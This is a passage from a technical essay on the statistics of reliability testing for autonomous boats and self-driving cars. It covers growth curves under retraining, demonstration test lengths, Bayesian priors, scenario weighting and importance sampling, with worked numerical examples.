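Despite these difficulties, the Department of Defense recommends "autonomy performance growth curves" in its 2025 guidebook. Testers plot failures and incorrect decisions, much as they would for a reliability growth curve. The department expects the curves to show when a system is falling behind, help predict when it will be good enough, and support major programme decisions.

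A change in reliability is easier to notice in a plot of incorrect decisions than in a plot of mission failures, because incorrect decisions happen more often. Suppose a boat makes an incorrect decision every 15 hours on average and has a mission failure every 75, and an update doubles both rates. Over the next 75 hours, testers can expect ten incorrect decisions instead of five, but only two mission failures instead of one. Neither increase would be conclusive.

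The department warns that analysts may choose an unsuitable model, estimate its parameters badly or ignore its assumptions. It adds that simple models may not suit complex systems and that most models don't account for changes in the environment. Its warnings don't mention retraining. The guidebook also lists the problems that each recommended method helps with. It doesn't list growth curves as helping with black-box components, systems that keep learning or missions that change, which are the three problems closest to retraining.

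Its support for forecasting is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council panel's advice against using growth models this way without thorough validation. The Waymo study is a good example of checking forecasts, but predicting the next takeover is much easier than predicting when a boat will reach 75 hours between mission failures, because the latter depends on controllers that nobody has trained yet.

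### Adapting the models to retraining

The simplest remedy is to use the National Research Council's model, which gives each version its own constant failure rate, instead of fitting one curve through several versions. This model suits a frozen controller well because the controller's behaviour changes in steps. For the boat whose retrained version failed at hours 530, 560 and 590, it gives an MTBOMF of 30 hours for the new version, while the power-law estimate is still 72 hours. However, the 30-hour estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three failures.

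Analysts can use more of the data by making the software version a variable in the model, alongside the operating conditions. For the boat that moved into harbours, the model could be

failure rate = exp(a + b × retrained + c × harbour)

where "retrained" and "harbour" are each 1 or 0. Fitted to the 18 failures in the table, it estimates that the harbour multiplies the failure rate by 20 and that retraining halves it. This removes the false impression that the boat got worse. But the 95% range for the effect of retraining runs from about a fifth of the original failure rate to a third above it, so even 1,050 hours of testing haven't shown that the new version is better.

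The model also assumes that retraining has the same proportional effect in both waters. If the new version is better in harbours but worse in open water, the model will average the two effects. Analysts can estimate a separate retraining effect for each condition, but each estimate then depends on fewer failures. Frequent releases also leave fewer failures per version. If Waymo had installed a new version every month, each would have had about nine takeovers, enough to estimate its takeover rate with a standard error of about a third of that rate.

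One way around this is to carry over some confidence from the previous version. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues give the old and new versions separate failure rates and ask the assessor for a limited belief about how the two are related. They then calculate reliability using the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. The assessor therefore doesn't have to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify.

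The belief still needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing each new version intensively in simulation, building libraries of regression tests and restricting how the system learns. They would accept extrapolating a trend as evidence of safety if someone could show that every update reduces hazardous failures, but they say that nobody has yet devised such an argument and that doing so may be infeasible.

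In a regression test, engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that the software still passes them. This catches lost abilities because engineers can compare the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Suppose the old controller fails 40 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30. Retraining might have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15 new ones, which engineers would miss if they compared only the totals. They should review those 15 before the boat goes back to sea, particularly if the old version had handled any of them reliably for years.

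If engineers train the controller on a fixed set of test scenarios, it may learn them without getting better at anything else, so testers need to keep some of them hidden. The set can also become outdated as the boat takes on new tasks. Its designers usually choose difficult situations, so testers can't convert a 3% failure rate on the set into failures per hour at sea.

### Trials on learned components

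*Reliability Engineering of Autonomous Systems incorporating Machine Learning* (Gula, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) proposes fitting growth models to the learning process itself, with a classifier's accuracy as the quantity that grows. It draws on a branch of learning theory that relates the number of training examples to the chance of reaching a chosen level of accuracy. Progress then depends on training data instead of test hours, which is closer to how a learned component improves.

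But the theory's usual guarantee holds only if the system is used in situations that resemble its training data. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, whereas Gula and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection as minor. If retraining removes 50 false detections and adds five missed pedestrians, accuracy rises while the car becomes more dangerous. They make only the modest claim that accuracy is suitable for classifiers that may indirectly inform autonomy.

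A 2025 trial went further, though it still used an image classifier. According to Pan and colleagues, Faddi and colleagues trained a neural network to sort small photographs into ten categories, attacked it with images altered to mislead it, and recorded its errors and accuracy as they retrained it. Growth models tracked the discovery of errors better when they included the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered during retraining, so a model that allowed only steady improvement would have missed the drops.

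This supports adding variables to growth models, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the results don't show how often a boat or car would fail in ordinary use. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues still listed growth models that include the model version as a direction for research. They say the field lacks a repository that records each failure with the exposure, operating conditions and software version. Militaries and companies could start by adding the version number to every failure report and every hour or mile logged.

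## How much testing shows that a requirement is met

Once engineers freeze a version of the survey boat, the navy can run a demonstration test on it with a fixed number of hours and a fixed limit on mission failures. The requirement is still an MTBOMF of 75 hours. Averaging 75 hours in the test isn't enough to show that the boat meets it, because a worse boat can do that by luck. A boat with a true MTBOMF of 60 hours has a one-in-three chance of having eight or fewer mission failures in 600 hours.

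### Deriving the test length

If the failure rate is constant, the number of mission failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean T/MTBOMF, and the chance of having none is exp(−T/MTBOMF). Suppose the true MTBOMF is a hair under 75 hours, so the boat just misses the requirement, and the navy will tolerate a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. For a test that allows no failures, the navy solves

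exp(−T/75) = 0.10

which gives T = 75 × ln 10, or about 173 hours.

If the navy allows one failure in a test of T hours, a system that averages 75 hours between failures has a chance of passing of exp(−a)(1 + a), where a = T/75. That chance falls to 10% when a is 3.89, so the test takes 292 hours. If the navy allows two failures, the test takes 399 hours.

Running the same calculation backwards gives the lower confidence bound for any test result. With r failures in T hours,

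lower confidence bound = T / (½ χ²)

where χ² is the chi-square quantile with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom at the chosen confidence level, a number from standard tables. Chi-square comes in through a mathematical identity: the chance of r or fewer Poisson events with mean a equals the chance that a chi-square variable with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom exceeds 2a. At 90% confidence, half the quantile is 2.30 for no failures, 3.89 for one and 5.32 for two. For eight it is 12.99, so the three boats that had eight mission failures in 600 hours averaged 75 hours but demonstrated only 46. To demonstrate 75 in that time, they could have had no more than four.

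"90% confidence" means that a boat with reliability below the bound would do this well in testing at most 10% of the time. People easily misread it as a 90% chance that this boat meets the requirement, but that chance also depends on how good the boat was likely to be before anyone tested it.

The 10% holds only if the navy keeps to its plan. Suppose a boat fails once in its 173-hour test. The programme office asks to extend the test to 292 hours, which would allow one failure, and after another failure it asks for 399. Each of the three tests is sound by itself, but a boat that just misses the requirement now has three opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing to about 18%.

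### What a short test costs the maker

The 10% is the buyer's risk, the chance of accepting a boat that isn't good enough. The maker's risk is the chance that a good boat fails the test. All the tests in this table have the same buyer's risk, but they treat good boats very differently:

| Mission failures allowed | Test hours | Chance of passing, MTBOMF 75 | MTBOMF 150 | MTBOMF 300 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
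| 0 | 173 | 10% | 32% | 56% |
| 1 | 292 | 10% | 42% | 75% |
| 2 | 399 | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| 4 | 600 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 13 | 1,422 | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A boat whose MTBOMF is twice the requirement passes the no-failure test only 32% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a boat would need an MTBOMF of about 1,640 hours, nearly 22 times the requirement. Alternatively, the navy can run a much longer test of 1,422 hours, or 59 days of continuous running, and allow up to 13 failures. A boat with twice the required MTBOMF would then have a 90% chance of passing.

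Few programmes want to pay for that, so they may lower the confidence level. At 80% confidence, the no-failure test takes 121 hours. A boat that averages 150 hours between failures passes 45% of the time, but a boat that falls just short of the requirement passes 20% of the time. Failure scoring also matters more in short tests. If no failures are allowed and one occurs, the result depends on whether it is attributed to the operator.

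### The 720-hour engine runs

In the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, Congress required engines for large uncrewed ships to run for 720 hours (30 days) without failure before the Navy could begin formal development of the ships. The rules barred all maintenance and human intervention during the run. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced in March 2024 that four engine configurations had passed, and it reported the sixth and last success that December (U.S. Navy, 2024).

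One 720-hour (30-day) run without a failure gives a lower bound of 720/2.30, or about 313 hours, on the mean time between failures at 90% confidence. At that confidence level, the result doesn't rule out an engine with only a 10% chance of running for 720 hours without failing. To show with 90% confidence that an engine has a 90% chance of lasting 30 days, its maker would need 22 failure-free runs in a row, or almost two years of running.

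The Navy said in December that the result indicates that propulsion systems are mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance. One run per engine is too little evidence for that conclusion where random failures are concerned. Pooling the six runs would raise the bound to about 1,880 hours, but only if the six different engine systems had the same failure rate, which nobody has shown.

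The Navy's conclusion is more reasonable for problems that build up steadily. If an engine's filters clog or its oil runs low after about 25 days, this will happen in nearly every run, and one 30-day test will probably reveal it. Much of the maintenance on a crewed ship exists to prevent these problems, so the test has some value, though it measures endurance better than failure rates.

The number of attempts a maker gets also matters. An engine with a 10% chance of finishing a run has a 27% chance of finishing at least one run in three. The last test took place between 19 June and 5 September 2024, which is 78 days. A 720-hour run takes 30 days, and the U.S. Navy didn't explain in its announcement how the team used the other 48. Setting up would take some of them, and the Navy says the first engine had 100 hours of pre-testing before its 720 hours. Pre-testing is a sensible way to find early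 failures, but those failures don't count against the engine.

Congress repealed the rule in December 2025 and told the Navy to write a 720-hour demonstration into each construction contract for medium and large uncrewed vessels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The new demonstration covers the main propulsion and electrical systems and can take place on land or at sea. The Navy can't accept a vessel until it certifies that the demonstration succeeded, and until then it must hold back at least 20% of the contract financing, or 10% for a small business.

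Naval News' *US Navy Certifies Rolls-Royce mtu Engines for Autonomous Ships* reports that two 720-hour (30-day) runs led to certification of the mtu Series 4000, which comes with 8, 12, 16 or 20 cylinders. The smaller Series 2000 qualified through component tests and thousands of hours in the field instead. If crews serviced the engines during those field hours, the hours are weak evidence that the engines can run for 30 days without servicing.

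None of this tests the controller. The last engine ran at a truck company's site in Utah, not on a ship. If an engine fails once per 313 hours and a controller once per 50, the two together fail once per 43 hours. A perfect engine would only raise that to 50. A House bill from May 2026 does address the controller. It would require uncrewed surface vessels to operate autonomously when communications and navigation signals fail, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. This requirement describes a capability, but a tester would still need a failure rate and a number of hours.

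### Hundreds of millions of miles

Fatal car crashes are much rarer than a mission failure every 75 hours, so the same arithmetic requires far more testing. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. The distance is ln 20 divided by the human fatality rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it.

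Zhao and colleagues recount that Google had offered Congress 1.4 million miles of road testing as evidence for its cars, about half a percent of that distance. RAND estimated that it would take far more driving still, about 5 billion miles, to show that a car was 20% safer than human drivers, because an improvement of that size is hard to distinguish from luck. Cars that good would be expected to have about 43 fatal crashes over those 5 billion miles.

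Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. This doesn't settle RAND's question, because RAND's figure assumes no fatalities, and Waymo's published comparison combines fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury. One fatal crash would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

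Waymo's record is strong for less rare types of crash. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. At 95% confidence, the chi-square formula gives an upper limit of 0.03 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with any injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

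The human figures need adjustments. One raises the rate of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human benchmarks also leave out freeways. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general finding. The institute identified 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

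Some cities contribute little to the total. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million miles. They had no serious-injury crashes there, which Waymo's website shows as a 100% reduction, but that record is consistent with a rate of up to 0.35 such crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22 in Atlanta. Concluding that Waymo's cars are safer there therefore depends partly on their record in other cities, which is reasonable evidence only if the streets and weather are similar enough.

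Most of the miles also come from a taxi service that Waymo had already judged ready for passengers, and the company calls the data "retrospective validation". It says it judges readiness through a separate safety case, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. Waymo kept updating its software, so this was not a demonstration test of an unchanged system. The record is good evidence for deciding whether to expand the service, but a developer has no such record before it puts its first car on the road.

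### Starting from a stated belief

A developer that has driven few test miles may still know something about the system's reliability from simulation, scenario tests or the design of a backup. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results. An assessor chooses a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When a test has few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

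In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a limited belief, as in their later work on updated software. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the survey boat's MTBOMF is at least 750 hours, ten times the requirement, and isn't willing to say anything more. Many priors fit that statement. The method looks for the one that makes a clean test least convincing:

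- It puts the whole 80% at exactly 750 hours, because a better boat would be even more likely to have a clean record.
- It puts nothing between 75 and 750 hours, because a boat in that range meets the requirement, and any probability there would help the claim.
- It puts the other 20% just under 75 hours, because that is the unacceptable boat with the best chance of surviving the test.

Only two possible boats are left. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the requirement is met is

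0.8 exp(−T/750) / [0.8 exp(−T/750) + 0.2 exp(−T/75)]

This reaches 90% after about 68 hours, compared with 173 for the standard test. The difference comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who was 50% sure before testing would need 183 hours, and one who was 90% sure would need no test.

Zhao and colleagues consider a developer that is 90% sure its cars have a fatality rate a hundred times lower than human drivers'. The developer needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. If it starts out only 10% sure, it needs 476 million. The researchers point out that their 95% confidence means something different from RAND's, but officials use both in the same way when they decide whether to accept a system.

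A failure changes the worst prior. A nearly perfect boat would almost never fail, so one failure counts most heavily against the requirement if the 80% is assigned to the most reliable boat the assessor thinks possible. If the assessor sets that limit at 10,000 hours, the boat needs 431 hours of testing with one failure, compared with 292 in the standard test. For the cars, Zhao and colleagues set the best possible rate at one fatality per 10^15 miles. Under their formula, one fatality raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. If the best possible rate were one per 10^12 miles, the distance would be about 920 million miles, although no road test could distinguish the two rates. The method is therefore most useful when the test has no failures, because after a failure the required amount of testing depends partly on a best possible rate that nobody can check.

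No amount of testing can support a claim of a lower failure rate than the one in the original belief, and that belief needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop, since engineers can verify such a system by ordinary means. This works better for requirements about avoiding collisions than for those about completing missions, because a vehicle that stops safely in mid-survey has still failed its mission.

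Sparrow and colleagues point to a precedent for relying on more than tests. The Pentagon fields weapons containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, rates that testers could never confirm by trial. But engineers understand how explosives go off much better than how a learned controller reaches its decisions. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

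### Planning an assurance test for self-driving cars

Prior knowledge can also help a developer choose a test. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, a test plan sets the number of cars, the number of days each car is tested and the maximum number of takeovers allowed. The method compares plans by the buyer's risk, the maker's risk, the chance that the cars pass and the length of the test.

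It calculates the risks after the result instead of before. The buyer's risk becomes the probability that a system that passed is actually unacceptable, and the maker's risk becomes the probability that one that failed was actually good. Suppose half the boat designs that reach a test have an MTBOMF of 60 hours and half have 150. These are the results for the shortest and longest tests in the earlier table:

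| | 173 hours, no failures | 1,422 hours, up to 13 failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Designs that pass | 19% | 46% |
| Poor designs among those that pass | 15% | 1.4% |
| Good designs among those that fail | 42% | 9% |

The longer test is better in every row but takes eight times as long, so neither plan is better on every criterion. The method discards a plan if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Planners then choose among the remaining plans, called the Pareto front, depending on whether they most want to save time, avoid bad purchases or avoid rejecting good designs.

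The paper takes its prior from the same two years of Waymo takeovers in California that Hong and colleagues analysed, so it relies on data from older software to predict how newer software will behave. One version of the method also allows for reliability growth. It judges the cars by their average takeover rate over a period that can extend well beyond the test, so they could pass partly because of improvements that nobody has made yet.

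### Ten copies of one controller

When the takeover rate is constant, one car driving for 100 days counts as the same test as 100 cars driving for one day under the planning method. By the same reasoning, ten boats could complete the 173-hour test in a little over 17 hours. Using ten boats has an advantage for testing machinery, because it covers ten separately built engines. But ten copies of a learned controller share any flaw left by training, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training may fail in the same way at the same time.

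Suppose the controller always fails in thick fog, which arrives about once per 50 hours, and never fails otherwise. Its MTBOMF is 50 hours, so it should fail the test. A single boat running for 173 hours has only a 3% chance of missing the fog and passing. Ten boats sailing together for 17.3 hours each have a 71% chance of passing, because they share the same 17.3 hours of weather and either all meet the fog or all miss it. In both cases, a pass would be recorded as 173 hours without a failure.

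Testing copies can still help. If the navy sends the ten boats to places where fog comes and goes independently, the chance of passing returns to 3%. The evidence is weak when boats that share a flaw also share the conditions that expose it. Spreading the boats out doesn't help with conditions that none of them encounters, such as ice if all ten are tested in July.

Analysts have a rough correction for shared conditions. If any two boats' failure counts have a correlation of ρ, then n boats provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten boats with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 5.3 independent boats. The 173 hours then count as about 91, and the lower confidence bound drops from 75 hours to about 39. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to reduce it in advance by running the boats at different times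 and places. They should also log the conditions each boat met as well as its hours.

Shared flaws also matter in service. Suppose a navy sends three boats on the same 24-hour survey so that at least one will finish. With an MTBOMF of 75 hours, each boat has a 27% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is about 2%. If the boats always fail together, that chance is 27%, and the two spares add nothing. The boats meet the 75-hour requirement in both cases, so a navy that relies on spares also needs a limit on how often several boats may fail at once. To check that limit, it would have to test some of the boats together, in the same waters and weather.

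## Estimating failure rates from scenarios and simulation

Most of a demonstration test takes place in conditions the controller handles well. If a boat fails only in fog, another clear day adds 24 hours to its record but almost no information about how it performs in fog. Testers can instead divide the operational profile into scenarios, estimate the chance of failure in each one, weight each estimate by how often the scenario occurs, and add the results. They can then run as many tests as they need in rare and difficult conditions, often in a simulator.

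### Weighting the scenarios

Suppose a driverless delivery van makes three kinds of trip:

| Scenario | Share of trips | Failure probability | Contribution to total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open road | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Roadworks | 1% | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| All trips | 100% | | 0.00068 |

The van fails on about one trip in 1,470. Roadworks account for nearly three-quarters of the failures but only 1% of the trips. If their share doubles to 2%, replacing open-road trips, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.0012, or one trip in 850, with no change to the controller. Engineers can also use the table to decide what to fix. Halving the failures in roadworks would help more than eliminating every failure on the open road and in rain.

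Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call the total the probability of failure per scenario. It is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of scenario i and θᵢ is the failure probability within it. Testers need to define failure and choose the unit over which to measure it. The researchers leave open whether a scenario, a trip or a mission is best. If the failure probability of 0.00068 applied to one encounter, and a mission had 50 independent encounters, about 3.3% of missions would fail.

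Dividing the profile into scenarios gives a more precise estimate from the same number of tests. In 10,000 trips drawn at random, the van would fail about seven times, and the standard error of the estimate would be 0.00026. If testers instead ran a third of the trips in each of the three scenarios, the standard error would fall to 0.00017.

The open road now limits the saving. The van would probably complete all 3,333 of its open-road trips without failure, but that would show only that its failure probability there is below 0.0009, at 95% confidence. Multiplied by 90%, this bound is 0.0008, which is more than the van's true total failure probability. Common, easy conditions therefore still need long tests, and the mileage problem remains for very rare failures.

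### Scenario testing and mileage testing

Developers often expect chosen scenarios to reveal more faults than ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues examined this expectation with a model from software testing. In the model, the system has one fault, which causes failures in a certain set of conditions, and engineers remove it completely if any test reveals it. If q is the failure probability before testing, the expected failure probability after t randomly drawn scenarios is q(1 − q)^t. For chosen scenarios, (1 − q)^t is replaced by the probability that none of them reveals the fault.

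Neither scenario testing nor mileage testing is always better. If the fault is equally likely to appear in every scenario, scenario testing does better only if each chosen test is more likely to reveal the fault than a random test. If the fault is confined to one scenario, and testers divide their tests equally among n scenarios, scenario testing does better when that scenario makes up well below 1/n of real use, and mileage testing does better when it makes up well above 1/n.

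For example, suppose the van's only fault stops it on one in 20 trips through roadworks. In 300 random trips, testers would have a 14% chance of finding the fault, because only about three of the trips would go through roadworks. With 100 trips in each scenario, they would have a 99% chance. Now suppose the fault instead affects one in 100 trips on the open road. Testers would have a 93% chance of finding it with random trips, but only a 63% chance with 100 trips in each scenario.

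Assuming a perfect fix makes both methods look more effective than they are when the fix is retraining. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A scenario test that finds ten such faults may improve the system less than a road test that finds one that often causes failures.

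### Checking small regions of input

A scenario such as rain still covers an enormous range of camera images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same weighted sum to much smaller regions. Its model estimates the probability that a classifier will mislabel a random input from the operational profile. The model combines the profile with checks of robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the same answer when an input changes slightly. Robustness alone isn't enough, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but mislabels every image of anything else.

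The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough for everything inside it to have the same correct label.
2. Use operational data to estimate how often an input will fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the classifier mislabels them.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add the results, and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

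In a simple trial, a classifier sorted pairs of numbers into two classes, and the researchers divided the possible pairs into 62,500 cells. The average error across the cells was 0.30%, or 0.49% when cells were weighted by how common their inputs were. The weighted figure was higher because errors were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. On an ordinary test set, the classifier had an error rate of 1.8%.

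Images have too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a short list of features, estimate the profile from those features, and check a random sample of regions. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other objects, and on a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training on deliberately misleading inputs improved the estimated reliability of the underwater classifier. The same kind of training reduced the ground vehicle's average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

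The model rests on seven assumptions. Three concern the cells:

- Correct labels are stable over some small distance, which the available data are sufficient to estimate.
- Every input in a cell smaller than that distance has the same label.
- Inputs within a cell are equally likely.

To calculate the uncertainty of the total, Dong and colleagues assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. For images only, they also assume that most of the uncertainty comes from checking a limited sample of regions.

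Another assumption is that the data represent the operational profile. Developers often break this assumption on purpose by collecting similar numbers of examples of each object so that the classifier learns them all. Dong and colleagues reply that analysts can reweight the data using expert knowledge and records from earlier products, and that they can estimate the profile without hand-labelled images.

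The remaining assumption, that the classifier does better than random guessing everywhere, is the most worrying for a learned controller. Many cells contain no labelled data, so the model relies on this assumption to treat the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct one. If a boat's classifier labels every kayak in one cell as driftwood, "driftwood" is counted as correct and the estimated error is zero. The researchers accept that the assumption is strong for a classifier that performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more of those cells. They doubt that any existing model is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions.

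Even an accurate result covers only classification. The researchers leave position estimates, detection timing and object tracking for later work. A wrong label may be harmless, so they use a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine) to relate the classifier's error rate to events such as the vehicle getting too close to a pipe.

### Accelerated testing

Engineers accelerate hardware tests by running equipment harder or hotter than normal. Pan and colleagues list heavier use, adversarial or corrupted inputs, and changes to the environment as the equivalents for AI. These tests produce failures sooner, but the raw failure rate no longer matches the rate in ordinary use. If testers know how much more often they ran each hard case than it occurs in real life, they can correct for the difference using a method called importance sampling.

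Suppose testers run 10,000 simulated trips with the van and put half of them in roadworks:

| Scenario | Share of real trips | Share of tests | Expected failures | Weight per failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open road | 90% | 25% | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Rain | 9% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Roadworks | 1% | 50% | 250 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 252.75 | | 6.8 |

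The weight is the share of real trips divided by the share of tests. Applying it gives the same estimate as before, 6.8 failures in 10,000 trips (0.00068), whereas the unweighted failure rate would appear to be about 2.5%.

The correction is right on average, but a single set of tests can still mislead. Most sets would include no open-road failures, but a single one would count as 3.6 failures, more than half of the true total. The method therefore works best when testers already know roughly where the failures are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples, so testers don't have to assume they have run enough tests.

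In traffic, the hard cases depend on what other drivers do from moment to moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which other vehicles sometimes make dangerous manoeuvres. Neural networks trained only on safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023) choose the manoeuvres. The researchers report that this makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than testing in natural traffic. They also used the method with a real car and augmented reality on highway and urban test tracks.

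Part I of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate a car's crash rate without any knowledge of how its software works. The paper describes the estimate as unbiased, which is true relative to its model of ordinary traffic, because the weights come from that model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated crash rate will be wrong, even though importance sampling needs few simulations to produce it.

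Li and colleagues describe an alternative called subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the van passes within two metres of a road worker on one trip in 100, one in 100 of those passes comes within half a metre, and one in ten of those closer passes ends in a collision. The collision probability is then one in 100,000 per trip, and testers can estimate each step from far fewer runs than they would need to estimate that probability directly.

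Some accelerated methods search for failures without estimating their rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 2,000 ordinary simulations in which a vehicle cut in front of a driverless truck, and saw no collisions. They then used two algorithms to look for crash-causing errors in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. A reinforcement-learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of its 300 evaluation runs, but tended to repeat the same kind of failure. A search using a generative model caused collisions in only 3.1%, but these were more varied and involved errors that were more likely to occur.

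Neither percentage is a failure rate, because the algorithms selected for harmful sensor errors and the researchers did not reweight the results to reflect how often such errors normally occur. The 2,000 runs without a collision do show, at 95% confidence, that the collision probability is below 0.15% in that scenario with that model of sensor error. The searches are more useful for fixing the system, because engineers can see which errors cause a crash and when. Warner and colleagues attributed five of the nine collisions from the generative search to the truck's planner. In the other four, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

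### When the tests themselves mislead

Li and colleagues reviewed the main ways of testing self-driving software and concluded that many are not effective or not valid. An effective method finds faults quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, and a valid one measures what it claims to. Many methods create danger by making other vehicles behave recklessly, then count the resulting crashes as failures of the car under test. A manual review of 192 simulated accidents attributed 151 to the other vehicles, so counting all 192 would overstate the tested car's failures almost fivefold.

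Repeated failures can also inflate a failure count. Li and colleagues describe a tool that generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The others differed only in details that should not have affected the car. Such repeats would be useful evidence that a failure is common if the scenarios were sampled at random from the operational profile, but in a search they may only show that the algorithm kept generating similar scenarios.

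Tests that concentrate on the hardest cases save effort if a car that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. The most serious finding by Li and colleagues is that five of the eight openly available driving systems they tested in simulation broke this rule, failing some cases that were easier than ones they had passed. One system merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the junction. When the researchers added another car ten metres behind that one, the system stopped and waited, although the extra car should have made no difference.

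Passing a scenario may not show that a system would also pass if the scenario started later in the same manoeuvre. With the Apollo system, a car that started braking at 27.5 metres per second needed 26 metres more to stop than one that had slowed to that speed from 30. Seven of the eight systems were inconsistent in braking, and all eight in acceleration. A scenario that specifies only current speeds and positions may therefore be too vague for testing a learned controller, because the controller's response can depend on what happened just before.

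Li and colleagues conclude that today's methods can't provide strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design driving systems to behave consistently. They doubt that anyone could ensure this in a system that learns the whole driving task from data. But their results weaken a weighted estimate less than a hardest-case test, because an estimate based on random samples from each scenario doesn't assume that a system that passes hard cases will also pass easy ones. The estimate also needs samples from the easy conditions, with realistic starting speeds and histories.

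### Scenarios nobody listed

The weights in the van's table add up to 100% only because its makers assumed that it covered every scenario. Suppose the van meets a flooded road, which isn't in the table, on one trip in 1,000 and fails on half of those trips. That adds 0.0005 to the total failure rate, about as much as doubling the weight on roadworks.

One way to account for unlisted conditions is to add an "other" category and assume that the van always fails in it. If the requirement is at most one failure per 1,000 trips, and the listed scenarios contribute 0.00068 failures per trip, then unlisted conditions can occur on no more than 0.032% of trips. To show this at 95% confidence, the company would need about 9,400 randomly chosen trips in which no unlisted condition occurs. Human drivers could make those trips, so the company could collect this evidence before the controller is ready.

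But listing more unusual conditions won't reveal every weakness. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore combine tests of basic driving skills with long simulated drives, in which unplanned situations can arise. These drives may reveal new combinations of known vehicles and roads, but they can't include a flood unless the simulator models water.

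### Uncertain and changing weights

Even when the list of scenarios is complete, an accurate estimate requires knowing what share of trips each scenario makes up. If roadworks could make up anywhere from 0.5% to 3% of the van's trips, its failure probability is between 0.0004 and 0.0017. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing a value in the middle.

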